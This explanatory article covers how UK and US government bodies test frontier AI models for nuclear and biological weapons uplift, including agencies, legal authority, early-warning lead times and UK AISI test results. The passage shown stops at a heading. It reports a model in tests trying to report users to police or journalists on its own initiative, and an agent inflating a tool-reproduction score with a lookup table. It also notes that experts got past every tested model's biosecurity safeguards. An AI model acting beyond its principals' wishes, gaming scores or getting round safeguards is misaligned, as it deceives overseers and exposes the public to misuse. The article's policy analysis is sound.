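# Government monitoring of AI models for nuclear and biological weapons risk

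## What is monitored, and which agencies do it

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. The United Kingdom began testing in November 2023, and the United States followed in 2024. Officials concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and sell. Where they can, officials test a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Supporters hope the tests will give early warning, so that someone can prepare before misuse becomes possible. Critics doubt that the warnings are reliable or that anyone heeds them, and they object to the delay, secrecy and restrictions on science.

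Most of the knowledge that worries officials is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Vaccine makers need virology, and power station engineers need reactor physics. A developer who removed all of this knowledge from a model would deprive them of it along with the rare misuser. Evaluators therefore have to assess how much a model would help someone who intended harm, which is harder to measure than what the model knows.

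### Capability, uplift and likelihood

A model that correctly answers difficult virology questions has a capability, but that capability may not help a person complete a harmful task. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much more likely a person is to succeed at such a task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 untrained people would complete a task using textbooks and a search engine, and that 5 in 100 would complete it if they also had a model. The uplift can correctly be described as three percentage points or as a factor of 2.5, although the second sounds much worse.

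A model's measured capability can overstate or understate the uplift it gives. A model with a perfect exam score gives no uplift if its user could have found the same answers just as easily in a library, while one with patchier knowledge might give a lot if it helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that is hard to pass on in writing, and a written exam hardly tests it.

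The likelihood of harm also depends on factors that are mostly outside the model. If N people attempt a task and each has a probability p of succeeding, the expected number of successes is N × p. Uplift is a change in p. N depends on how many people want to attempt the task, which is for police and intelligence services to assess, though a helpful model could also raise N by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up. The danger may therefore be small despite an alarming test result, or large despite a modest one, depending on how many people are trying.

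Most government tests measure capability because it is the easiest of these to measure. The US government is still working out how to measure uplift. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comments on draft recommended practices for measuring it until February 22, 2027.

### Why the nuclear and biological cases differ

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants, which governments run or closely supervise, and existing stocks are guarded. Instructions are not enough without the material, so a model's nuclear knowledge matters most to a state with a weapons program or a group that already has the material.

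Biology has no ingredient that is scarce in the same way. Universities, hospitals and small companies around the world have the equipment and the skilled staff. Lack of know-how is therefore a larger part of what keeps a misuser from making a weapon, and AI models can supply know-how. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes two ways AI could increase the danger. Language models, which power ordinary chatbots, mainly increase the number of people who could make and release a biological weapon. Some specialized models, trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, could also increase the worst possible harm, because they might help design a pathogen that existing medicines do not work against. According to the commentary, only a very small number of the specialized models merited government evaluation yet,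 but the line between the two kinds of model was blurring because language models can now operate the biological ones directly.

Biology also has physical checkpoints. The main one is the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen both the order and the customer. This screening works regardless of what any AI model knows, and the stronger it is, the less worrying a given level of AI capability should be.

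### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with an access agreement, because developers in both countries take part voluntarily. The developer then supplies the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions are useful because testers can't tell from a commercial model's refusal whether it could have answered the question. Safeguards can also fail, and users can remove them from an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model after release.

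The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the fullest official description of what should happen next. President Joe Biden issued the directive, and his successor has since rescinded it. For nuclear risks, it required automated tests, which officials were to update regularly, and a system through which human experts could question the model. Testers were to examine each model largely as they received it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities the original version does not show. They had 30 days from receiving a model to finish their initial evaluation.

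Automated tests are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can put to a model and score. They are easy to repeat, so evaluators can compare this year's model with last year's. Exact scores can make these tests look more settled than they are. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that was open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". In red teaming, experts play the part of a misuser to see what a model would provide. This covers some of what automated tests miss, because an expert can rephrase a question, follow up on a vague answer and notice that a confident one is wrong. But red teaming is slow, and few people have the right expertise.

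Finally, the evaluators report their findings. Under the 2024 directive, they were to give them to the developer, with any suggested fixes, before the model's release, and also to the president's national security adviser and other agencies. A developer may compare the findings with its own capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. The directive did not give any agency the power to block a model's release.

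The monitoring described so far is of models. AI companies do most of the monitoring of users. They run classifiers, which are automated systems that sort conversations into categories (here, concerning or benign), and staff may then review an account or close it. Testing shows what a model would provide if someone asked, even if nobody ever does, while user monitoring shows who is asking, but only on services that the company controls. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model to their own computer, the developer cannot see how it is used, so only testing is still possible. NIST's published account of its agreements covers access to models and joint research, but does not mention access to users' conversations.

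### The agencies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models in areas critical to national security and public safety. UK AISI's first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of test results.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and renamed it CAISSI in fall 2026 to match the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The older initials remain more familiar. Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is the industry's main point of contact in the government and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities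 that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits nuclear weapons, which the 2024 directive had excluded from the institute's remit and assigned to the Energy Department.

Within the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, does this work. It has worked with Anthropic to test the company's model Claude. The directive told NNSA to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, and to find technical and legal ways to move companies' models into them quickly and securely. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, the equivalent job for cyberattacks, and told it to coordinate with NNSA on nuclear matters.

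Responsibility for biological weapons was split among agencies. CAISI was to run the unclassified tests, while the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI were to draw up a plan for classified ones. The White House asked that the plan include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for offensive weapons development. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and a secret government program that studies how to make them, even to test a chatbot, may look much like a violation to other countries.

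The agencies coordinate through a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its formation in November 2024, with the institute as chair and members from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Members develop tests, assess risks jointly and take part in red teaming on threats including nuclear and biological ones. The taskforce is meant to combine CAISI's relationships with companies and the other agencies' weapons expertise.

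The British and American institutes also jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024, according to UK AISI. Comparable bodies exist in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere. UK AISI reported that an international network of evaluators met in Seoul in July 2026.

### What the testing rests on

Biden signed the national security memorandum on October 24, 2024. It gave NNSA 120 days to develop its capability to test AI models for nuclear risk, gave CAISI 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and set a 270-day deadline for the first annual report to the president. All three deadlines fell during the term of President Donald Trump, who left the memorandum in force for more than a year.

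None of it is in force now. In early June 2026 Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier document "and associated guidance". A fact sheet released with it, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said the Biden text had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. It calls for testing whether the systems the government uses are reliable and secure, but its public text contains no order to test any model for nuclear or biological risk. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain such an order.

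An executive order from the same week, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closer. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. But the director of NSA decides which models qualify based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but excellent at virology would fall outside the scheme. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) took the two June directives together as a sign of a more cautious stance. That seems fair for cyber risk, but the public texts contain less about nuclear and biological weapons than the document they replaced.

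A policy plan and a set of contracts remain public. The plan is the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces in full as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To improve biosecurity, it also recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. These recommendations are for federal agencies and do not require developers to submit models.

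Hopkins welcomed the plan but warned CAISI against trying to test for everything. It argued that dozens of expensive biological evaluations would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers, so the agency should start with pandemics and work backward to the capabilities that would make one possible. However, an evaluator who looks only for the worst case will miss smaller attacks, which may be easier to carry out.

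The contracts are access agreements between CAISI and AI developers. CAISI's predecessor announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The assessments NIST published in 2026 include CAISI's evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

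The agreements NIST has announced are with American companies. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models, and evaluators mostly have to wait until launch to test them. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the downloadable files due by July 27, the British and American institutes assessed it jointly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking but not biology. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment when a misuser could have the capability it describes. It is close to zero if a model is first tested after anyone can download it, although a test of an earlier American model with similar abilities could still provide some.

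### Why nuclear testing needs the state

American law treats nuclear weapons information unlike any other kind. Most government secrets are information that the government produced or controls and that an official decided to classify. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the information. Lawyers call such material "born secret" because, on the government's reading, a private citizen who worked out a weapon design would have created restricted data even if no official had ever seen it.

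It is unclear how far courts would accept that reading. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can bind people who have not seen classified documents. How the statute applies to a model's output is just as unsettled, because Congress wrote it long before machines could write technical text.

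A company has trouble testing its own model because a good test needs questions with known answers, and the answers that matter most are secret. Staff without security clearances cannot tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but wrong. If the model does produce a correct answer, the company may then be storing restricted data on ordinary computers, and a better test makes this more likely. The company also cannot simply ask the government to mark the answers, because an official who confirmed a correct answer would reveal the secret.

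Having people with clearances test the model on government premises solves the company's legal problem, but the company must then trust the state with a model worth a great deal of money. It may also learn that its model has failed without learning exactly how, and independent scientists cannot repeat the test. Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, so a company can hire virologists, write its own questions and publish the scores. Several do, which is why the public record on biological risk is far longer than the one on nuclear risk.

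## The argument that public evaluators give early warning

Secrecy law gives governments a special role in testing models for nuclear knowledge, but not for biological knowledge. Supporters of public testing make an argument that covers both fields. It rests on six premises, any of which could be false.

1. Companies know more about their models than governments do. This fails where anyone can examine the model, or where the company has not found out what its own model can do.
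2. Governments hold information about threats that companies cannot see. This fails if intelligence agencies keep it from the testers, or if experts outside government know as much.
3. A public body has less reason than a company to play down a worrying result. This fails if the government has its own stake in the company's success.
4. One tester can compare all developers, including foreign ones and those that release open-weight models. This fails if important developers refuse access, or if the tester cannot examine their models under similar conditions.
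5. The finding comes early enough for someone to prepare. This fails if a misuser could have the capability before the preparations are finished.
6. Someone can and will act on the finding. This fails if nobody has the authority, the money or a plan.

The argument depends heavily on timing. An evaluator with access to every model, the best intelligence and no conflict of interest could still give no warning if its findings came too late or nobody used them.

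### How the idea developed

The idea goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help build weapons. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before training a large new model, a developer would study weaker ones for early warning signs and try to forecast the new model's results. A sufficiently bad result would be a reason to delay or pause the training. Outside auditors would be guaranteed a minimum period for testing before release, and companies would report worrying findings to policymakers.

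In that version the warning went mainly to the developer, who would respond by changing the model or holding it back. Governments would receive reports and perhaps regulate. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace a company's own testing, because its staff know the design and have deeper access than outsiders. They also listed several ways testing could fail. Evaluators cannot test for dangers they have not thought of. Some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts from smaller ones unreliable. People may also release a dangerous model because they trust a reassuring result too much.

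A year later, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, applied the idea to biology in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They wanted models tested before release so that biosecurity measures could follow, with every test tied to a threshold and a response fixed in advance. At the time there was no agreement on how worrying a given score was. That August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). The report called it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when catastrophic risks would develop. It recommended regularly assessing general-purpose models and watching a few areas of progress, such as how well those models give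 experimental instructions and how far automated laboratories reduce the need for skill.

By November 2025 the argument gave government a much larger role. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, described AI risk as "a public problem in private hands". They argued that many of the most important responses lie outside AI, in biodefense or the protection of power and water systems, and take time to build. Testing American models before release would show officials which abilities were probably about to spread, because cheaper, foreign and open-weight models have consistently reached the same abilities soon afterward. The warning, which in 2023 was meant to help engineers decide when to stop, was now also meant to help officials decide what to prepare for.

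The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, made the case again in 2026, after two new models showed a large jump in hacking ability. To achieve what it called "readiness", IFP wanted CAISI to test all important models continuously, whether open or proprietary, domestic or foreign, and to combine the results with classified information. It proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year instead of about $15 million. The Johns Hopkins center's commentary on the AI Action Plan repeated the center's earlier advice that testers should put pandemics first.

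### What companies and governments know

Companies keep much of what they know about their newest models from competitors, and so from everyone else. IFP described briefings for policymakers as infrequent and "high-level and sanitized". But companies do not know everything about their own models. For example, Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could do much better when prompted to reason step by step. Once a company releases an open-weight model, it loses much of its advantage in knowledge, because anyone can study the files.

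Even where companies do know more, a government can learn from them only if they cooperate. Egan and colleagues write that lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer against working with the government on weapons assessments because of possible liability and regulation. A company has more reason to follow such advice when it expects the results to be alarming.

Some of what governments know concerns people who might use these weapons. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving nonstate groups and biological weapons, as CNAS recounted. A company cannot read that record, but an evaluator who has read it could check whether a model would have helped those groups overcome whatever stopped them. Outsiders cannot tell whether intelligence agencies share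 such details with the people who write the tests. The premise that governments have relevant knowledge that companies lack is also weaker for biology than for nuclear weapons, because less of the relevant knowledge is secret.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay in TIME, pointed out that companies lack classified intelligence, while governments lack the companies' technical knowledge and data on suspicious users. They proposed partnerships in which people with security clearances on both sides would work together. That seems the right conclusion from the first two premises, which support pooling knowledge more than handing the whole job to the state.

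### Why the tester should be public

Companies have reasons to say less than they know about their models. In 2024 Google agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no such report, published a brief one three weeks later, and took more than a month to provide a fuller safety evaluation, as Egan and colleagues recounted. Openness can also bring criticism, as it did when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in certain tests, often tried to report misbehaving users to the police or journalists. Later tests showed that several competitors' models sometimes did the same, but their makers had not mentioned it.

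Governments have their own interests, though. The United States wants its AI companies to lead the world, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded several of them $200 million contracts. CAISI also needs the companies' goodwill, because they can withdraw access to their models at any time. An agency in that position may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about an American model. It might also be tempted to exaggerate a danger to justify its budget.

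The case for a single tester is easier to check because the US government has published comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and gave it an unpublished programming test, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that a single tester can correct a developer's account, although contradicting a Chinese company is politically easy for an American agency. A public finding against an American developer would be stronger evidence of the agency's independence.

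CAISI still needed help from the American companies, whose models it tested with some safeguards switched off. Groups outside government also compare models from many developers, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models on biology, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A public body can add secret information and a direct route to the agencies that would have to respond.

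### How much time a warning gives

The lead time from an evaluator's finding depends on whether the closed model's safeguards hold. If they hold, a misuser has to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, so the lead time runs from the finding until that model arrives. If they fail on the day the closed model is released, the lead time ends that day. Either way, the warning comes early enough only if the lead time is longer than the response takes.

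SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and found that the model outscored human experts on tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI released it on April 23. If SecureBio had finished its findings on the last day of access, the warning would have come two weeks before the release.

Several estimates of g exist, but none is for biology. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 16, 2026, is six to seven months for hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was eight months behind the US frontier, according to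 Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The last column of the table adds each gap to GPT-5.5's release date.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Gap | An open-weight equal of GPT-5.5 would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 3 months | late July 2026 |
| May 2026 | Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General | about 8 months | late December 2026 |
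| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months | late August 2026 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | about 6 months | late October 2026 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | late August to late November 2026 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | late October to late November 2026 |

Adding the two weeks before release gives a lead time of 15 to 37 weeks. The estimates do not form a trend because they come from tests of different abilities.

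Open models may trail closed ones by longer than their scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) holds that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science blog's weekly roundup, notes that Epoch AI's four-month figure relies on a generous definition of catching up. Rankings based on users' preferences can make the gap look much shorter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one such ranking when it launched in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the joint British and American assessment published by NIST found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

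Estimates of the gap in biology are mostly guesswork. UK AISI warned readers against using its hacking results to infer any other ability. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. On a public test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, against 90.9 for Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for GPT-5.5. So many models score near the maximum that the test cannot separate them well. The similar scores therefore make it risky to assume a six-month gap in biology, but they do not prove that the gap is small.

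Someone who wants to misuse a model may also have to wait longer than g, because the largest open-weight models need powerful servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match frontier models. But anyone with money can rent a server, so the extra delay protects only against less determined people.

### When the open-weight model comes first

The calculation changes if the first model to reach a dangerous level is open-weight. Then g is zero, and the only lead time is whatever the evaluator gets before the files go online. If Kimi K3 had been that first model, the evaluator would have had less than two weeks, because the files were due eleven days after launch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights from the start, and CAISI's assessment is dated 22 days later. If GLM-5.2 had been the first model at its level, the lead time would have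 been minus 22 days. It was not the first, so tests of GPT-5.2 the previous December could have given the warning.

Open release is already common among specialized biological models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential. Of these, 61.5 percent were fully open source, or about one in seven of the leading tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 tools. Evaluators may have no earlier closed version of an open tool to test, and an academic group that posts its work online has no access agreement with a government. The early-warning argument is therefore weakest for these models, even though they might make the worst possible harm more severe.

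### What someone could do in the time

Suppose an evaluator finds a worrying biological ability in a closed model, and open-weight models are four months behind. In the two weeks before release, the developer can strengthen its classifiers. Over the following months, officials can tell DNA suppliers what kind of AI help customers may soon have, and the suppliers can update their screening software and check suspicious customers more closely.

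Even updating software can take longer than planned. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools exposed a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft worked on fixes with industry and government, but some were still incomplete on November 1, according to Egan and colleagues. Pannu and colleagues called screening critical but insufficient, because some groups and countries will not comply with it.

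Other responses take longer than four months, or even eight. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, and they still took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization. Legislation is slow too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) named the introduction of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in the Senate on February 4, only the first step toward passing it, as the most significant policy development it had found.

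A lead time of this length is enough to strengthen existing defenses, but probably too short to build new ones. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, therefore urged governments to write response plans in advance, agree on "triggers" for activating them, and rehearse them regularly. This preparation makes early warning more useful, but it also makes it less clear how much warning is needed. A government that has to prepare before the warning could tighten DNA screening now, whatever the models' scores. The warning then matters mainly for measures that are too costly or disruptive to keep in place all the time.

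A longer lead time also does not guarantee a response. IFP wrote that the federal government had more than a year of warning about AI hacking and was still largely unprepared when Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 arrived.

### The objection from gradual change

Critics can object that evaluators cannot warn of the moment when models become dangerous, because there is no such moment. If each model is a little more helpful to weapons builders than the last, any line between safe and dangerous is arbitrary, and an evaluator's announcement that a model has crossed it depends as much on where the line was drawn as on what the model can do.

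The line can still be useful even though it is arbitrary. Rivers also rise gradually, and flood services issue warnings at heights they have chosen in advance. Gradual change also helps with forecasting. UK AISI found that the length of hacking task a model could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. If officials set a threshold at four times the present level, and the trend held, they would have about sixteen months before the best models reached it, which is twice the largest gap in the table above. This is close to the original idea of learning from weaker models before stronger ones exist. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that evaluators could watch models approach a danger level.

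Flood services, however, have decades of records showing which streets flood at which water levels. Nobody has comparable records for AI and biological weapons, so thresholds depend largely on expert judgment, and a company or government can move one it finds inconvenient. Officials may also stop listening if every new model brings another warning of slightly greater danger.

Progress can also be sudden. UK AISI described the April 2026 advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since testing began. Such a jump is a clear event for evaluators to report, but it makes forecasts based on the earlier trend wrong. Evaluators need to follow the trend to give earlier warning, and to test each new model to catch jumps that the trend doesn't predict.

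### The objection from smaller attacks

Hersman and Nelson argued that companies and their advisers concentrate on one scenario, a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus, and neglect chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious diseases, which could also kill many people. These require different technical steps, so a model's results on pandemic tests are a poor guide to how much it would help with them. Someone who uses AI for a smaller chemical attack may also be practising for a later biological one.

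Pannu and colleagues had already given the main reply, which is that testing for every possible biological misuse would be an impossibly large job, and that restrictions based on such tests would hold back too much science and public health preparedness. Comparing expected deaths can also support their choice to put pandemics first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical attack that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, and that a man-made pandemic that would kill 10 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected deaths are 10 a year from the chemical attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. But the order reverses if the chance of the pandemic is below 1 in a million, and there is no history of deliberate pandemics from which to estimate that chance.

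Pannu and colleagues are persuasive about where a small biology team should begin, but their reasoning does not justify leaving chemical weapons untested. Chemists would do that testing, so it would hardly compete for the same experts. No model test can address the worry about rehearsals, because the evidence that someone is practicing for an attack would be in the companies' records of their users.

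## Government tests of biological and chemical knowledge

Early warning depends on testers being able to tell how much a new model would help with dangerous biology or chemistry. Most of the public evidence comes from UK AISI, which has released models' scores on scientific questions, laboratory planning and troubleshooting, and more recently on a harder task where a model has to build something that works.

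### Rebuilding biological AI tools

UK AISI's newest biology result, released on October 26, 2026, concerns specialized biological models, or tools. Some developers describe such a tool in a paper but keep its code and files private, partly to control who can use it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI models could rebuild a tool from a published description.

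The testers gave four language models either a paper's abstract or its full text, along with the original training data. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs without a person's help. They had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The testers then scored each rebuilt tool on the same measure as the original, so 100 percent meant equal performance.

The study used three common research tools as stand-ins. The simplest is a commercial program for designing molecules that the researchers did not name. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates the shapes and is much more complex.

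All four models matched the molecule program, with average scores between 99.2 and 101.6 percent. On ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 percent with the full paper and 101.0 percent with only the abstract. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached 97.7 percent on its best attempt. No model clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. The average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule program and $31 for RFdiffusion3.

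For the simpler tools, keeping the code private is therefore a weak barrier. Publishing only an abstract might not add much protection. Access to the full paper raised the four models' average scores on ProteinMPNN by 5 to 9 points and made no real difference on the molecule program. Each average comes from only three attempts, so these differences are rough estimates. The agents also had the right training data, which a developer could withhold.

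An agent could score above 100 percent without building a better tool, because the agents were trying to raise one number that the original designers had no reason to maximize. The researchers also found moderate evidence that some models had memorized parts of the published tools, and ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years.

The scores on RFdiffusion3, the hardest task, were the most misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100 percent and appeared to reproduce the tool perfectly, but it had built a lookup table instead of a working tool. The researchers found that 86 to 98 percent of its proteins were near-copies of known structures. Claude Opus 5's best score, 60 percent, was probably inflated too. Almost none of its proteins contained a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100, and proteins without it may be easier to get right.

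SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model, which OpenAI gave to selected organizations in June 2026, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. In the October study, the same model had a lower average score than Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on ProteinMPNN, and it only appeared to succeed on RFdiffusion3. Testers working to a release deadline may have little time for the inspection needed to detect such a false success.

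On the same day, UK AISI released a second biology study, which tested whether removing sensitive data before training makes open-weight protein models safer. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the filtering was effective and selective, but someone might be able to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model. The two studies were UK AISI's only posts on chemistry or biology in 2026 up to late November. Over the same period, it released separate assessments of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3.

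### Two years of British results

The fullest government record is still UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, the newest from October 2025, so it leaves out every model released in the past year. The institute promised regular editions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but had not listed a second by late November 2026.

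UK AISI measured models' scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. A model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. For comparison, UK AISI gave the questions to people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. These experts scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology.

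In 2022 the models scored about 40 percent below the biology experts. A model first outscored the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60 percent above them. These percentages are relative to the experts' baseline of 38 out of 100, so the best model scored about 61 and still lost more than a third of the marks.

| Test | Experts' score | First model above the experts | Best result by late 2025 |
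|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | early 2024 | about 60% above the experts |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | by late 2025 | a smaller lead than in biology |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | mid-2024 | almost 90% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | mid-2025 | above the experts |

UK AISI tested planning by asking models to write instructions for laboratory procedures. Two grading models marked each plan from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 meant the plan lacked something essential. In late 2024, models first wrote plans that scored in the feasible range. UK AISI had some of the plans carried out in a laboratory, which gives these marks a firmer basis than those from a purely written exam. Models did less well when a task had many linked steps. On one genetic design exercise, they could find the pieces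 but struggled to produce a complete design.

The image questions are modeled on a beginner who photographs a problem and asks what went wrong. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. They then overtook the experts within months, so a reassuring result can quickly go out of date.

Some dates in the table may be too early. UK AISI dated each result by the model's original release, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. A model may therefore appear to have surpassed the experts some months before the tested version existed.

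UK AISI published a snapshot of its chemistry and biology tests in May 2024 but did not publish the trend until December 2025, nearly two years after the first model had outperformed the biology experts. Officials and companies received results earlier. UK AISI wrote in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments. If this sharing works, the delay in publication mattered more to scientists, DNA suppliers and others who don't receive the findings directly.

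UK AISI also tested how well companies' safeguards kept their models from helping with biological misuse. Its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tried. This took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. UK AISI expected a beginner to need far longer. The improvement in safeguards could lengthen lead times, but it was uneven across companies and did not extend to open-weight models.

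### What CAISI has published

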